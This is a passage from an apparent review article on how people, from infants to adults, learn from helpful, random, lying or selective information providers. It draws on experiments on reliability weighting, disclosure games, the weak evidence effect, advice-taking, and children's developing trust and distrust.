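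The statement would be true in more cases if people who answered "random" also counted, since they had at least noticed that the provider was not helping. According to the same abstract, people struggled to identify misleading strategies, which fits the 3% and 5% well.

Therefore, only the groups with a cover story can show that people interpret clues as if the provider were helpful even when they know that the provider is unhelpful. Someone without a cover story who mistook a misleading provider for a helpful one was right to infer a tight rectangle, given that belief.

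Learners were better at spotting hostile providers in the buried-money game, but Montague and colleagues had warned them that the informant might be hostile, and hostile informants in that game could be caught lying. In the 2023 experiments, the misleading clues were all true, and participants who were not given a story had no warning that someone might want them to fail.

### Whether practice as a provider helps

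The 2023 paper ends by suggesting an experiment in which people play the misleading provider before they play the learner. To understand a misleading provider's clues, a learner has to imagine being that provider while also working out where the rectangle is. People who had just played that role might do better as learners because they could draw on the experience. Alister and colleagues reasoned that if they did not, something other than a failure to imagine what the provider was doing must be causing their difficulty.

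Alister and colleagues reported in 2024 that practice at deceiving did not help learners work out an unhelpful provider's strategy. In Experiment 3 of their 2026 article, which examined the same question, they also found that people struggled to stop interpreting random clues as helpful, and that those who had been providers themselves struggled most.

This looks like the opposite of what Shafto and colleagues found in 2014. In two of their experiments, learners who had already taught came closer to the model than those who had only heard about a teacher. In the rectangle game, the learners who had not taught had also clicked through the same rectangles one by one, so the advantage came from having chosen clues rather than from knowing which shapes to expect.

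Shafto and colleagues attributed this to people's memory of the clues they had chosen, and they expected people with more teaching experience in a domain to match the model more closely.

The evidence for the benefit in the rectangle game is fairly weak because it comes from 18 people and from the trials with one green and one red mark. But a similar advantage appeared in the cause-and-effect experiment, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

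Remembering a provider's past choices should help learners interpret clues more when the provider is helpful than when the provider is misleading. In the row of three cells, a learner who remembered a misleading provider's choices perfectly would still be only 55% sure of length 3 after learning that cell 2 is inside. People therefore learn less about any particular clue from practice at misleading than from practice at helping.

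This can't be the whole explanation, because a practised deceiver has something more definite to remember in the rectangle game. Anybody who has put two marks close together inside a large rectangle should recognise the trick when somebody else uses it. But perhaps few people used it. Most players in the pirate game preferred clues that revealed nothing, even when they knew that the other side was trusting. Someone who practised in that way would have learned to be uninformative and have no misleading choices to remember.

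The result with random clues is more interesting, because practice at choosing clues made people worse at interpreting them. Choosing clues for somebody else requires thinking about what each mark will convey, and people who have just done this may keep looking for a purpose in marks that a computer placed at random. Those who had practised helping would also remember marking corners, and so would draw rectangles tightly around the clues. Practice at misleading should have led people to draw larger rectangles instead.

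The findings from 2014 and 2026 may then describe the same effect. In the 2014 rectangle experiment, everybody who taught first then learned from clues they believed a teacher had picked, and none of them saw clues they believed were random. If teaching makes people read more purpose into any clue, it would have brought those learners closer to the model, because their clues were supposed to have a purpose. The same tendency would move people away from the model when a computer had picked the cells.

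## Experiments with unreliable, lying or selective providers

In the rectangle game, players have to imagine possible shapes and a provider's motives at the same time. If they follow unhelpful clues only because doing both is difficult, they should stop when the task gets easier. Several experiments can be used to check this. In some, the provider's unreliability is stated on the screen. In others, providers lie or choose which true things to tell.

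### Sources with a printed reliability score

In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) used a task in which participants did not have to work out the sources' motives. On each trial, a computer picked red or blue as the correct colour. Participants then scrolled through six squares, each showing one source's prediction, with the probability that the source was right printed above. They chose a colour and immediately found out whether they were right. The five online experiments had 23 to 32 participants each, who each did about 300 trials.

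An ideal learner adds up the log-odds of each source, which is the logarithm of the probability that the source is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A square that is right 65% of the time adds 0.62 in favour of the colour it shows, and a 55% square adds 0.20, so one 65% square slightly outweighs three 55% squares. A 50% square adds nothing. A 35% square adds −0.62, so it is as useful as a 65% square to anyone who reads its red as blue. The instructions explained all this and compared a 50% square to a coin flip.

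The table shows how strongly one extra square moved people towards its colour. The numbers come from two experiments with 32 participants each, one with sources that were at least 50% reliable and the other with sources that were at most 50% reliable.

| Printed reliability | Pull towards the colour shown |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.73 |
| 55% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.34 beside better sources, 0.28 beside worse ones |
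| 45% | −0.08 |
| 35% | −0.66 |

The 50% squares had about half as much influence as the 55% squares, although they should have had none. The 45% and 35% squares should have had as much influence as the 55% and 65% squares, respectively, but in the opposite direction. Instead, people practically ignored the 45% squares and gave the 35% squares much less weight than they should have.

Ota and colleagues explain this with a model in which people multiply each source's log-odds by one number and then add a constant in favour of whatever colour the square shows. The estimate of the constant was above zero in all five experiments, though in one of them zero was still a plausible value. Because of this constant, people treated 50% sources as if they were right 54% to 62% of the time. The constant also offsets the evidence from sources that are usually wrong. With the average values from the experiment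 that had only poor sources, people would treat a 45% source as if it were right about 49% of the time, so it would have almost no influence.

The exact percentages, but not the direction of the bias, depend on an assumption about how randomly people choose, which the model cannot estimate separately.

Nobody picked the colours in this task, so people can lean towards a useless source without thinking that someone is trying to help them. Ota and colleagues consider three possible reasons for this. Seeing more of a colour may nudge people towards it. People may also expect information to have a point, and so not quite believe that a source is useless. Or they may use the 50% squares to break ties, much as they would toss a coin.

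Breaking ties would not reduce accuracy, and in four of the five experiments people who relied more on the 50% squares were not significantly less accurate. But tie-breaking would not explain why the 45% squares lost their influence. A direct effect of the colour on people's choices explains both results. Only the second reason, an expectation that information serves a purpose, resembles an assumption of helpfulness.

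Participants also knew that the 50% squares influenced them. When Ota and colleagues asked how much these squares had influenced a choice, people reported more influence when more of the squares agreed with that choice. In the rectangle game too, many people who knew that the provider was unhelpful drew the rectangle that a helpful provider would have suggested.

Reversing the colour a source reports seems to take effort. People who saw only sources that were right 50% of the time or less chose the correct colour 58% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw only sources that were right 50% of the time or more, although both groups' squares were equally informative. The first group also gave the first square 31% less weight than the last, compared with 11% less in the second group. This could happen if translating each colour into its opposite interferes with remembering the earlier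 ones.

### Working out which sources lie

People seldom see a printed score for the sources they meet, so Schulz and colleagues had participants learn about sources from experience. Participants played citizens of an imaginary planet who had to decide which of two policies, green or blue, was better. On each trial, five experts from a news station each endorsed one policy. Participants said how confident they were in each policy and then got feedback. They saw four stations for 28 trials each, followed by six test trials without feedback.

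Each expert at the helpful station endorsed the better policy 75% of the time, compared with 50% at the random station and 25% at the opposite station. Experts at the fourth station were biased towards blue, endorsing it 90% of the time when it was better and 50% of the time when green was better.

The biased station is the hardest to interpret. If three of its five experts endorse the blue policy, Bayes' rule gives only a 19% probability that blue is better, because a better blue policy would usually have got four or five endorsements. If the three endorsements came from the helpful station, the probability would be 75%.

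In the first experiment, 123 people learned the truth after every trial. On average, they learned to follow the helpful station, reverse the opposite one's advice and give the random one much less weight. But they started out trusting. During the first seven trials with the random station, they leaned towards whatever its experts endorsed, and even in the final test they gave it a little weight, though it deserved none. Their accuracy with the opposite station began at chance and ended almost as high as with the helpful one.

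Few people learned to allow for the station's bias. After a 3–2 vote for blue, participants were almost undecided on average, when they should have been fairly sure of green.

The other 111 people got only a noisy report of the truth, from a second panel of experts who were each right 75% of the time. In the first half of their trials with the opposite station, they did worse than chance because they believed it. In the second half they rose to chance, as someone who ignored the station would. Noisy feedback barely hurts an ideal learner, so the information lost to noise explains little of the difference.

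These early trials are better evidence that people tend to trust providers than the fitted priors are, because the model has nine adjustable parameters and Schulz and colleagues warn that some of them are intertwined.

Schulz and colleagues also used the first experiment to test whether people learned faster from evidence that a station was helpful than from evidence that it was not, which the rectangle studies cannot show. The ratio of the two speeds averaged 1.09, not significantly different from 1. At first, people overestimated how helpful sources were, but they did not clearly discount later evidence that sources were unhelpful.

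Lies told for money are harder to learn about, because people may never discover the truth. Three online experiments, with 102, 108 and 100 participants, used a card game to study this. Two players see the same seven cards, some red and some blue, and a computer secretly picks one card for each player. Each player reports the colour of their card, and a report of blue beats a report of red, whether or not the reports are true. Participants then rated how honest the other player's report was. The reports came from earlier participants, and nobody found out who had lied.

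The best evidence of a lie is how surprising the report is. If six of the seven cards are red and the other player reports blue, a lie is quite likely. Participants used this evidence, but they were also more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, even though their own lies did not predict the other player's. When the stakes rose from a penny to £5 a round in the third experiment, participants lied more often and became more suspicious, although the reports they judged were no less honest than before.

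In the first experiment, participants suspected 26% of the reports, and about a quarter were lies. Their level of suspicion was about right overall, even though they identified only 44% of the lies. In the second experiment, half of the reports were lies, but participants suspected only 34%. They could have noticed the increase without feedback, because other players reported blue far more often than the cards on the table made likely. So people can have about the right amount of suspicion for one environment and too little for another. Truth-default theory, which holds that people believe others until something makes them suspicious, would predict this.

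A provider can deceive by telling the truth if the learner expects a lie. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, studied a game in which a sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more and recommends one. The two players' interests conflict. The study estimated that 62.5% of senders were trying to deceive, some by making a true recommendation that they expected the receiver to reject.

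Many receivers trusted the recommendation, and only about 9% said they had ignored it. But only the sender knew the payments, so receivers could not tell that their interests conflicted with the sender's. Their trust is therefore much easier to defend than that of rectangle players who had read that Ellie earned more when they failed.

### What silence should tell a learner

Providers who can't lie may still be able to withhold information. Suppose that restaurants have hygiene ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can hide a rating but can't fake one. If customers assumed that a hidden rating was average, restaurants with a 4 or 5 would display theirs. The hidden ratings would then average 2, so restaurants with a 3 would display theirs too. The remaining 1s and 2s would average 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 would do the same. Customers could then conclude that any hidden rating is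 a 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on receivers treating silence as bad news, and in the laboratory they don't do so enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders revealed good information and hid bad information, and that many receivers were too optimistic about the hidden information unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately, so hiding low numbers was a sensible response.

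In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) repeated this game with 303 people at the University of Nottingham and tried two ways of making receivers more sceptical. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. Two receivers then reported the number or guessed it. Senders earned more when the guesses were high, and receivers earned more when their guesses were close to the number. Neither side got feedback.

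In the basic version, senders revealed 8% of the 1s, 27% of the 2s, 63% of the 3s, 84% of the 4s and 90% of the 5s. In a second version, receivers could chat with each other for up to a minute before guessing. In a third, the instructions described restaurants deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, which British students see in real life.

| Version | Average number that senders hid | Receivers' average guess |
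|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| Receivers could chat | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Restaurant ratings | 1.82 | 2.19 |

Neither change made a significant difference to the guesses. This counts against Alister and colleagues' suggestion, made about the rectangle game, that people would deal with unhelpful providers much better if the task were less abstract. But this is only one familiar setting, and customers may be less suspicious of a hidden hygiene rating than car buyers are of a salesman.

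Receivers' guesses about the hidden numbers were not very far off. A receiver who thought that silence carried no information would guess 3, and the average guess in the basic version was about 70% of the way from 3 to the true average. The guesses were much further from 1, the only number that would be hidden under complete unravelling, but this was mostly because senders hid numbers they should have revealed. For example, senders hid 37% of their 3s, even though staying silent with a 3 led to an average guess of 2.26. A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 would have earned less than one who always guessed 2.

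It can also be rational for receivers not to be fully sceptical if the sender may have had nothing to reveal. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proved that receivers should be more sceptical of incomplete disclosure when they expect the sender to have more evidence.

In the game with five numbers, if one sender in ten cannot reveal the number and the rest behave sensibly, hidden numbers average 1.71. If three in ten cannot, they average 2.28, almost exactly what Nottingham receivers guessed. In the experiment all senders could reveal their numbers, and receivers knew this. But outside the laboratory a rating is often missing because nobody got round to posting it, and receivers may have relied on that experience.

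Montero and Sheth did find two signs that receivers could do better. Guesses fell slightly over the 30 rounds, and people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning guessed lower. Both are easier to explain if receivers had to think to work out what silence meant than if they held a fixed belief about senders' means.

Real providers usually have several things to reveal or hide. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) examines how disclosure changes when a product has more than one relevant attribute. According to the paper, experiments with a single attribute usually find that receivers are too optimistic about hidden information.

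### When a provider shows only the best evidence

A learner can notice when a provider stays silent, but not when a provider with a lot of evidence shows only the most favourable piece. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of selection with concealment in the laboratory, using a sender who draws verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The main predictions of the theory held. An earlier version of the paper (2024) concluded that selection often distorts communication more than concealment does, and that some receivers partly neglected selection. Receivers who neglect selection treat the best of many pieces of evidence as if it were typical.

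*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) shows the consequences of this mistake with the Stick Contest, a game designed to resemble a trial. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer", and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each can show the judge one stick, and the judge knows what both contestants want.

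If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, the average has a 47% chance of being above 5 inches before the judge sees a stick (it can also be exactly 5). The table shows that chance after the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a stick.

| Length of the stick | If the contestant picked it at random | If it is the longest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
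| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A 6-inch stick is above average, so on its own it supports "longer". But if a contestant who wants to show a long stick can find nothing better than 6 inches, the other four must be 6 inches or shorter. In the weak evidence effect, weak support for a conclusion makes people believe it less. This looks irrational if nobody selected the evidence, but it follows from Bayes' rule if the evidence came from someone who would have shown stronger evidence if they had any.

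Barnett and colleagues' model resembles the provider's equation for teaching, except that a persuader prefers clues that raise belief in a chosen conclusion, whether or not it is true. The parameter β sets the strength of this preference. When β is 0, the persuader picks at random, as in the table's middle column. As β grows, the persuader's choices approach those of the contestant in the last column, who always shows the longest stick.

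Barnett and colleagues tested 723 people online. Participants first saw an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge, saw one stick and gave a rating on a slider, where 50 was neutral. Of the participants, 485 had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When they saw a weak one, such as 6 inches from the contestant who wanted "longer", their average rating was 34.7, on the opposite side of neutral from the contestant's. The other 238 had expected something less than the strongest stick, and their average was 50.1.

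Many people therefore discount evidence from an interested party, as the model predicts, and they are the ones who expect that party to choose it selectively. If the contestant always shows the best stick, they still discount it too little, since 34.7 is far from 3. A smaller discount would be justified if the contestant had a moderate β and so sometimes showed a weaker stick.

The model comparison is less decisive than the behavioural results. The pragmatic model that took account of each person's expectations scored −16.4 on a measure where lower is better, while the best rival, in which people have a minimum standard for evidence, scored −13.3. Each score had a standard error of more than 9. The experiment also measured people's expectations instead of assigning them, so people who expected weak sticks may have been less attentive in general, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. Attention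 checks and participants' written explanations make this less likely.

Still, a rival model in which people only compare evidence with a standard doesn't explain why the effect appears in one group but not the other. A learner who couldn't reason about how a provider with a stake in the outcome selects evidence wouldn't show the effect. So people's difficulty with misleading providers in the rectangle game can't be a general inability to reason about unhelpful people.

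### Following advice and ignoring it

People also follow advice when they have had every chance to learn how good it is. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024), 153 people chose repeatedly between two cards, drawn from a set of four that paid out with different probabilities. An artificial teacher, whose accuracy varied, also chose a card on every trial, but participants saw its choice on only 60% of trials. The other trials show how often people would have agreed with the teacher without seeing its choice.

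They agreed with it 48% of the time when they couldn't see its choice and 66% when they could. The size of this effect was fairly stable for each person from one day to the next, with a correlation of 0.73.

Pereg and colleagues then fitted models of how people learn from rewards. Participants learned which cards tended to give rewards and whether following the teacher did. Fitting the data also required a fixed bonus for the recommended card, which stays the same whatever the teacher's record. This bonus resembles the constant that Ota and colleagues found for coloured squares, and it could reflect trust in teachers, politeness or the prominence of the recommended card.

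Many studies of advice suggest the opposite. In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then see another person's estimate and can revise their own. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, the best revision is their average. People usually move much less than halfway toward the other estimate, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting.

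A Bayesian learner might reasonably discount advice too. The ideal weight on advice depends on how large the adviser's errors tend to be compared with your own. If you think they are one and a half times as large, you should move only 31% of the way towards the advice, because the weight falls with the square of the error. You also know the reasons behind your own estimate and seldom know the adviser's. But the belief that advisers make larger errors can't justify everyone's discounting, because people can't all be more accurate than the average person advising them.

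### When people trust too much and when they trust too little

People in the advice experiments already have their own answer, such as an estimate of a distance, when they receive advice, so they can weigh one against the other. Players in the rectangle game start with a blank board, and participants in the imaginary planet experiment have no other information about the policies. They have nothing to weigh the provider's clue against, so following it is the obvious default.

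If this is right, asking people to draw a rectangle before the first clue could weaken the helpful bias by giving them a guess of their own to defend. Alister and colleagues suggest measuring people's prior expectations this way, but doing so might change the behaviour that those expectations are supposed to explain. An experimenter could check by asking only half of the participants to draw a rectangle first.

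It also matters whether people can tell from the provider's motive which way to adjust. A contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" exaggerates length, so the judge knows to shift towards "shorter". A silent sender is hiding a low value. In both games people shift the right way, though not always far enough. In the rectangle game, the misleading provider wants the guess to be wrong, and a player who knows this still has to work out that the trick usually involves a large rectangle.

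People underused the 45% and 35% squares even though these clearly indicate the opposite colour, so a clear direction is not enough by itself for people to make full use of evidence. However, they had to reverse several squares in a row and remember the total, while the judge in the Stick Contest had only one stick to interpret.

Whether people appear to trust too much or too little depends partly on which sources experimenters choose to test. A source that is right half the time deserves no weight, so any weight is too much. A very good source deserves a lot of weight, so most mistakes will give it too little. Suppose a learner faces stations whose experts are right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, expects a typical expert to be right 60% of the time, and moves only halfway from that expectation to the truth. This learner will treat the stations as 67.5%, 55% and 42.5% reliable. The learner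 will trust the good station too little, trust the random one too much and not fully reverse the lying one's advice, all because they treat sources as more alike than they are.

Schulz and colleagues found roughly this pattern with noisy feedback. Compared with people who learned the truth each time, participants who got noisy feedback relied less on the helpful station, reversed the opposite station's information less, and still gave weight to the random station. A pure assumption of helpfulness would predict the extra trust in the random and opposite stations but not the reduced trust in the helpful one. An experiment with only random and hostile providers can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict too much trust in such providers.

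## Studies of children

Adults who play the rectangle game have decades of experience with other people, so their guesses can't show the source of their assumption that others are helpful. Studies of children show how early this assumption appears and how readily children give it up.

### What children conclude from a lesson

In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave four- and five-year-olds a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling out a yellow tube made the toy squeak. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a pair of mirrors, all of which the children could find for themselves.

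In the first experiment, an adult told 25 children that she would show them how her toy worked, and she made it squeak twice. She did the same for 20 others, then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For another 20, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. She did not make it squeak for the last 20. She then left each child to play with the toy.

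The second experiment had four groups of 16 children. The adult taught one group directly. Two other groups watched from about two metres away while she gave the same lesson to another child or to their own parent. The last group overheard her say to herself that she liked to make the toy squeak.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
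|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: a lesson | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An accidental squeak | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |
| Experiment 2: a lesson | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson for another child | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for a parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult pleasing herself | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

The model predicts that a lesson will narrow children's search. Suppose the toy is known to squeak, and a second part is equally likely to light up or do nothing. If somebody finds the squeak by trying parts at random, the child learns nothing about the second part, so the probability that it does nothing stays at 1/2. But a helper who knew about a light would probably have shown it. Showing only the squeak is consistent with either version of the toy, while showing a squeak and a light is consistent with only one.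 The probability that there is no light therefore approaches 1 over repeated rounds of reasoning, as in the two-clue example from Yang and colleagues. If the teacher is interrupted, she might have been about to show a light, so the probability should stay near 1/2.

A helper also chooses clues to suit what the listener already believes. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as they do, and so can learn from that child's lesson. A parent may know different things, so the child can conclude less from what the parent leaves out.

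The main tests in the first experiment compared the taught children with the average of the other groups, so they don't show that the lesson differed from each alternative. Children who saw the interrupted lesson fell between the taught children and the rest in how many actions they tried and how long they spent on the squeaker, which would make sense if some of them thought the adult had finished. In the second experiment, as Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge, children may simply have paid less attention when the lesson was for their parent.

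Play is also an indirect measure of belief. A child might keep playing with the squeaker because an adult seemed to recommend it, while suspecting that the toy did more.

Still, preschoolers relied on the presumption of help most when the adult knew the toy, had apparently finished, and was teaching a child. The preschoolers had no way to know that the adult was withholding three functions.

### Noticing what a teacher left out

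In *Learning in the Social Context*, Gweon (2012) studied how children judge a teacher who leaves something out. Fifty-two six- and seven-year-olds first explored a toy and learned everything it did. A puppet who "knew all about the toy" then taught an Elmo puppet by showing one function. On a 20-point scale, children gave the teacher an average of 17.3 if this was the toy's only function and 14.0 if the toy had three more. They gave about 3 to a puppet who called familiar objects by the wrong names, so they considered leaving things out a much milder fault than saying something false.

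In a second experiment, with 198 children, the same puppet went on to demonstrate the squeaker on the pipe toy. Some children had already seen the puppet show the first toy's only function, others one of four functions, and others all four. The table gives the average number of seconds each group spent on the squeaker in their first 30 seconds of play.

| What the puppet had shown before | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 |
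|---|---|---|---|
| The only function | 17.9 | 17.6 | 20.1 |
| One of four functions | 16.8 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| All four functions | 13.1 | 16.9 | 17.4 |

Six-year-olds searched more widely after the puppet had left something out. Those who had seen all four functions demonstrated stayed with the squeaker for longer, so the wider search was not just due to expecting the second toy to have as many functions as the first. Five-year-olds showed a similar pattern that fell just short of significance (p = 0.058), and four-year-olds did not show it. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues later published this line of research in *Sins of omission*.

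A single omission by the puppet teacher reduced the time six-year-olds spent on the squeaker from about two-thirds of the 30 seconds to 45%. Learners with a very strong prior that the puppet was helpful would have changed their behavior much less. Six-year-olds quickly revise what they assume about a teacher they have just met when they know exactly what the teacher could have shown.

Younger children needed more help to notice that a teacher had left something out. In *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018), children rated two puppets, each of which showed them one function of a toy. One toy had only that function, and the other had four. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the puppet that showed its toy's only function 15.3 on a scale from 0 to 20, and the puppet that left out three functions 8.3, whichever they saw first.

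Four- and five-year-olds rated the complete teacher higher than the incomplete one only when they saw the complete teacher first. Four-year-olds then gave the complete teacher 17.6 and the incomplete one 11.6, and five-year-olds gave them 16.3 and 10.3. When the incomplete teacher came first, neither age group rated the two significantly differently. First rating a puppet who named objects correctly did not help either. But when 32 four-year-olds watched both teachers and then chose the better one, 23 chose the complete teacher.

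Gweon and Asaba think that young children have trouble thinking of the better lesson the teacher could have given. Four-year-olds seem to infer that there is no light when the lesson doesn't show one, but often fail to judge the teacher as less helpful once they discover the light. This is a puzzle for the Bayesian model because both inferences use the same probability, that a helpful teacher would leave the light out. The question "How helpful was he?" is also vague, so some children may have been rating his friendliness until a comparison made the question clearer.

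Adults do better at this. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, showed 1,024 adults cartoons of a teacher demonstrating some or all functions of a device. Adults gave lower ratings to teachers who left out functions they knew about, especially useful ones, and were more lenient when the teacher didn't know about the missing functions. A Bayesian model that infers the teacher's quality, a number much like α, accounted for 96% of the variation between the average ratings in 15 conditions. So when adults can see everything a provider knew, they can judge a provider who tells only part of the truth.

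### Believing somebody who keeps saying false things

Three-year-olds often go on trusting a person whose statements turn out to be false. In each of eight rounds of an experiment by Vikram Jaswal and his students at the University of Virginia, an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups. She told some children that it was under the other cup, and for others she silently put an arrow on that cup. At first, both groups tended to search the wrong cup. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to search the cup without it, but those who heard her speak kept believing her.

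A favourable prior alone would have to be very strong to explain why a child still trusts an adult after seven false statements. With the prior that Shafto and colleagues fitted to three-year-olds in 2012, a child should stop trusting her after three and choose the other cup from the fourth round. A child with the same starting expectation would need a prior with a strength of almost 9, instead of 3, to trust her after seven.

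The arrow group's results are also hard to explain if the prior concerns only the adult's intentions, because she was equally misleading with the arrow. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers one explanation. A child who still trusts the adult can reinterpret an unfamiliar signal, such as a marker on a cup. They might decide, for example, that the arrow means "not here". Familiar signals are much harder to reinterpret. An earlier experiment by Couillard and Woodward fits this explanation. Over ten trials, three-year-olds were more likely to keep searching under an empty bowl when an adult pointed to it than when she put a marker on it.

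If this is right, the children with the arrow may have trusted the adult as much as the others did. In the model's terms, they would have kept α above 0 and changed their minds about the convention. Their success would then not be evidence that three-year-olds can distrust someone.

Seeing a person trick others doesn't make three-year-olds much less trusting of that person either. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* describes an experiment in which children watched videos of adults helping or tricking people who were looking for stickers. When the adults then told the children where to look, three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers. Four- and five-year-olds were less trusting in general, including of the helpers.

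### When distrust appears

Children start to favour good sources long before they reject bad ones. *The development of social learning* (Ishikawa and Itakura, 2024) reviews a study in which eight-month-olds saw faces look towards a box where an animal might appear. One face was always right and the other was right one time in four. The infants looked longer at the places the reliable face indicated.

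Children learn to reject a bad source later, and in stages. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind person over a mean one. Four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, showed that they understood that what a known liar says is false. Children also began at about four to recognise a lie when told only that the speaker intended to deceive them, and they improved at this during their fifth and sixth years. This last task is the closest to the rectangle game with a cover story.

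According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children begin to distrust people with opposing interests, such as opponents in a competitive game, at around five. Children of the Hai||om, a San people in Namibia, distrusted such opponents but did not deceive them. This slightly supports what Alister and colleagues found in adults, because it suggests that deceiving and detecting deception can develop separately.

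*Preschoolers Continually Adjust Their Epistemic Trust Based on an Informant's Ongoing Accuracy* describes 120 children between four and seven who played four rounds of a sticker game with an adult who was wrong exactly once. The children adjusted their trust from one round to the next as they learned more about her accuracy. However, Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) found a preference for other people's word in children up to the age of nine, mainly when they were unsure how reliable the person was.

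These ages are broadly consistent with the decline in expected helpfulness that Eaves and Shafto estimated, but their separate fits varied so much that the behavioural studies are better evidence of that decline.

### Where a presumption of help could come from

Children could learn from experience that adults mostly help. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, analysed recorded conversations between mothers and children aged two to six. The children gave 732 answers to their mothers' questions. The mothers responded to 226 of these answers, confirming 144, contradicting 26 and asking again after 56. These proportions must partly reflect how often the children were right.

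A child who expects adults to behave like this can learn even from a neutral question. Suppose an adult confirms 80% of right guesses, contradicts 20% of wrong ones, and otherwise asks, "Is that your final guess?" The adult then asks this after 20% of right guesses and 80% of wrong ones. A child who has guessed between two cups and hears the question should lower the probability of being right from 1/2 to 1/5.

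Four- and five-year-olds changed their answers more often when the person asking knew where the sticker was than when she didn't. They apparently took the question as a hint from someone who wanted them to succeed. This inference is sophisticated, but it works only if the person is helpful, and a knowledgeable opponent could exploit it.

The ability to consider where examples come from appears even earlier. In another of Gweon's studies, 15-month-olds watched an experimenter take squeaking balls out of a box. Whether they expected a new ball to squeak depended on how many she took, how common such balls were in the box, and how she picked them. So infants seem to have some of the reasoning the model requires. These results don't show whether the presumption of help is learned or innate.

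### A strong prior or trouble acting on distrust

The evidence from six-year-olds fits a favourable but revisable prior well. They expect a complete lesson, notice when a lesson is incomplete, and search more widely afterwards. But three-year-olds in the sticker games keep trusting the informant after a few rounds have given them enough evidence to stop. A Bayesian learner with a prior that fits their behaviour elsewhere would have stopped by then.

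Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013), in *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, proposed that young children can do the opposite of what a cue indicates, and that their main difficulty is rejecting a specific direction from another person. They tested this in five studies with 212 three- and four-year-olds. The arrow experiment is consistent with their proposal, since three-year-olds there learned to search the cup without the arrow.

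Children's answers may also hide their doubts. In *The Quest for Truth*, a 2025 study, some children tested a surprising claim and found it false. Yet 43% of those who had met one type of experimenter and 29% of those who had met another still said they agreed with the claim. These children can't have been relying on a prior about the experimenter's honesty, because they had seen that the claim was false. They may have agreed out of politeness or because they didn't want to contradict an adult.

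A third possibility combines the two readings. *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2017) suggests that preschoolers overlook deception because of a trusting stance that supports verbal communication. *Epistemology for Beginners* proposes that young children can understand that a statement is false, but that their trust often hides this ability. If so, the presumption may be part of how children interpret what people say, and a few false statements from one person would do little to change it.

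On balance, children's trust is better explained by difficulty rejecting what somebody says at age three, and by a revisable prior from about age six. Most studies compare different children at each age and record a few choices from each child, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations. Following each child through many rounds with one partner would help. *Trusting Wisely* (2026) does this with a repeated trust game and computational models of how children learn from what a partner does.

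### From children to adults

Adults in the rectangle game can't be making the three-year-olds' mistake, at least not in the same form. They know what deception is, and most of those who had read that Ellie wanted them to fail described her as unhelpful. The tasks also differ in that a child who distrusts an adult has only one other cup to choose, while a player who distrusts Ellie has hundreds of other rectangles.

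Children's results also cannot show that adults' bias is left over from childhood. If the presumption of help is roughly neutral by the age of five or six, something else would have to produce the bias in adults. If it remains strong when people are unsure about a source, as Plate and colleagues' results suggest, it could continue into adulthood. Comparing children and adults on different tasks does not settle this, but studying the same people over many years would.

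Younger children's trouble with imagining a better lesson is more likely to carry over to adults. It would fit the contrast between the treasure game, which showed adults every possible map, and the rectangle game. Experimenters could test this with the comparison that helped four-year-olds. Before the target block, they could show adults the marks that a helpful provider and a misleading provider each chose for the same large rectangle, side by side. In the 2023 experiments, each person saw only one provider's marks. If adults have trouble imagining better marks, the comparison should lead them to draw larger rectangles for the misleading provider. If it makes no difference, the problem is probably not a lack of imagination.

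## Which explanations fit the findings

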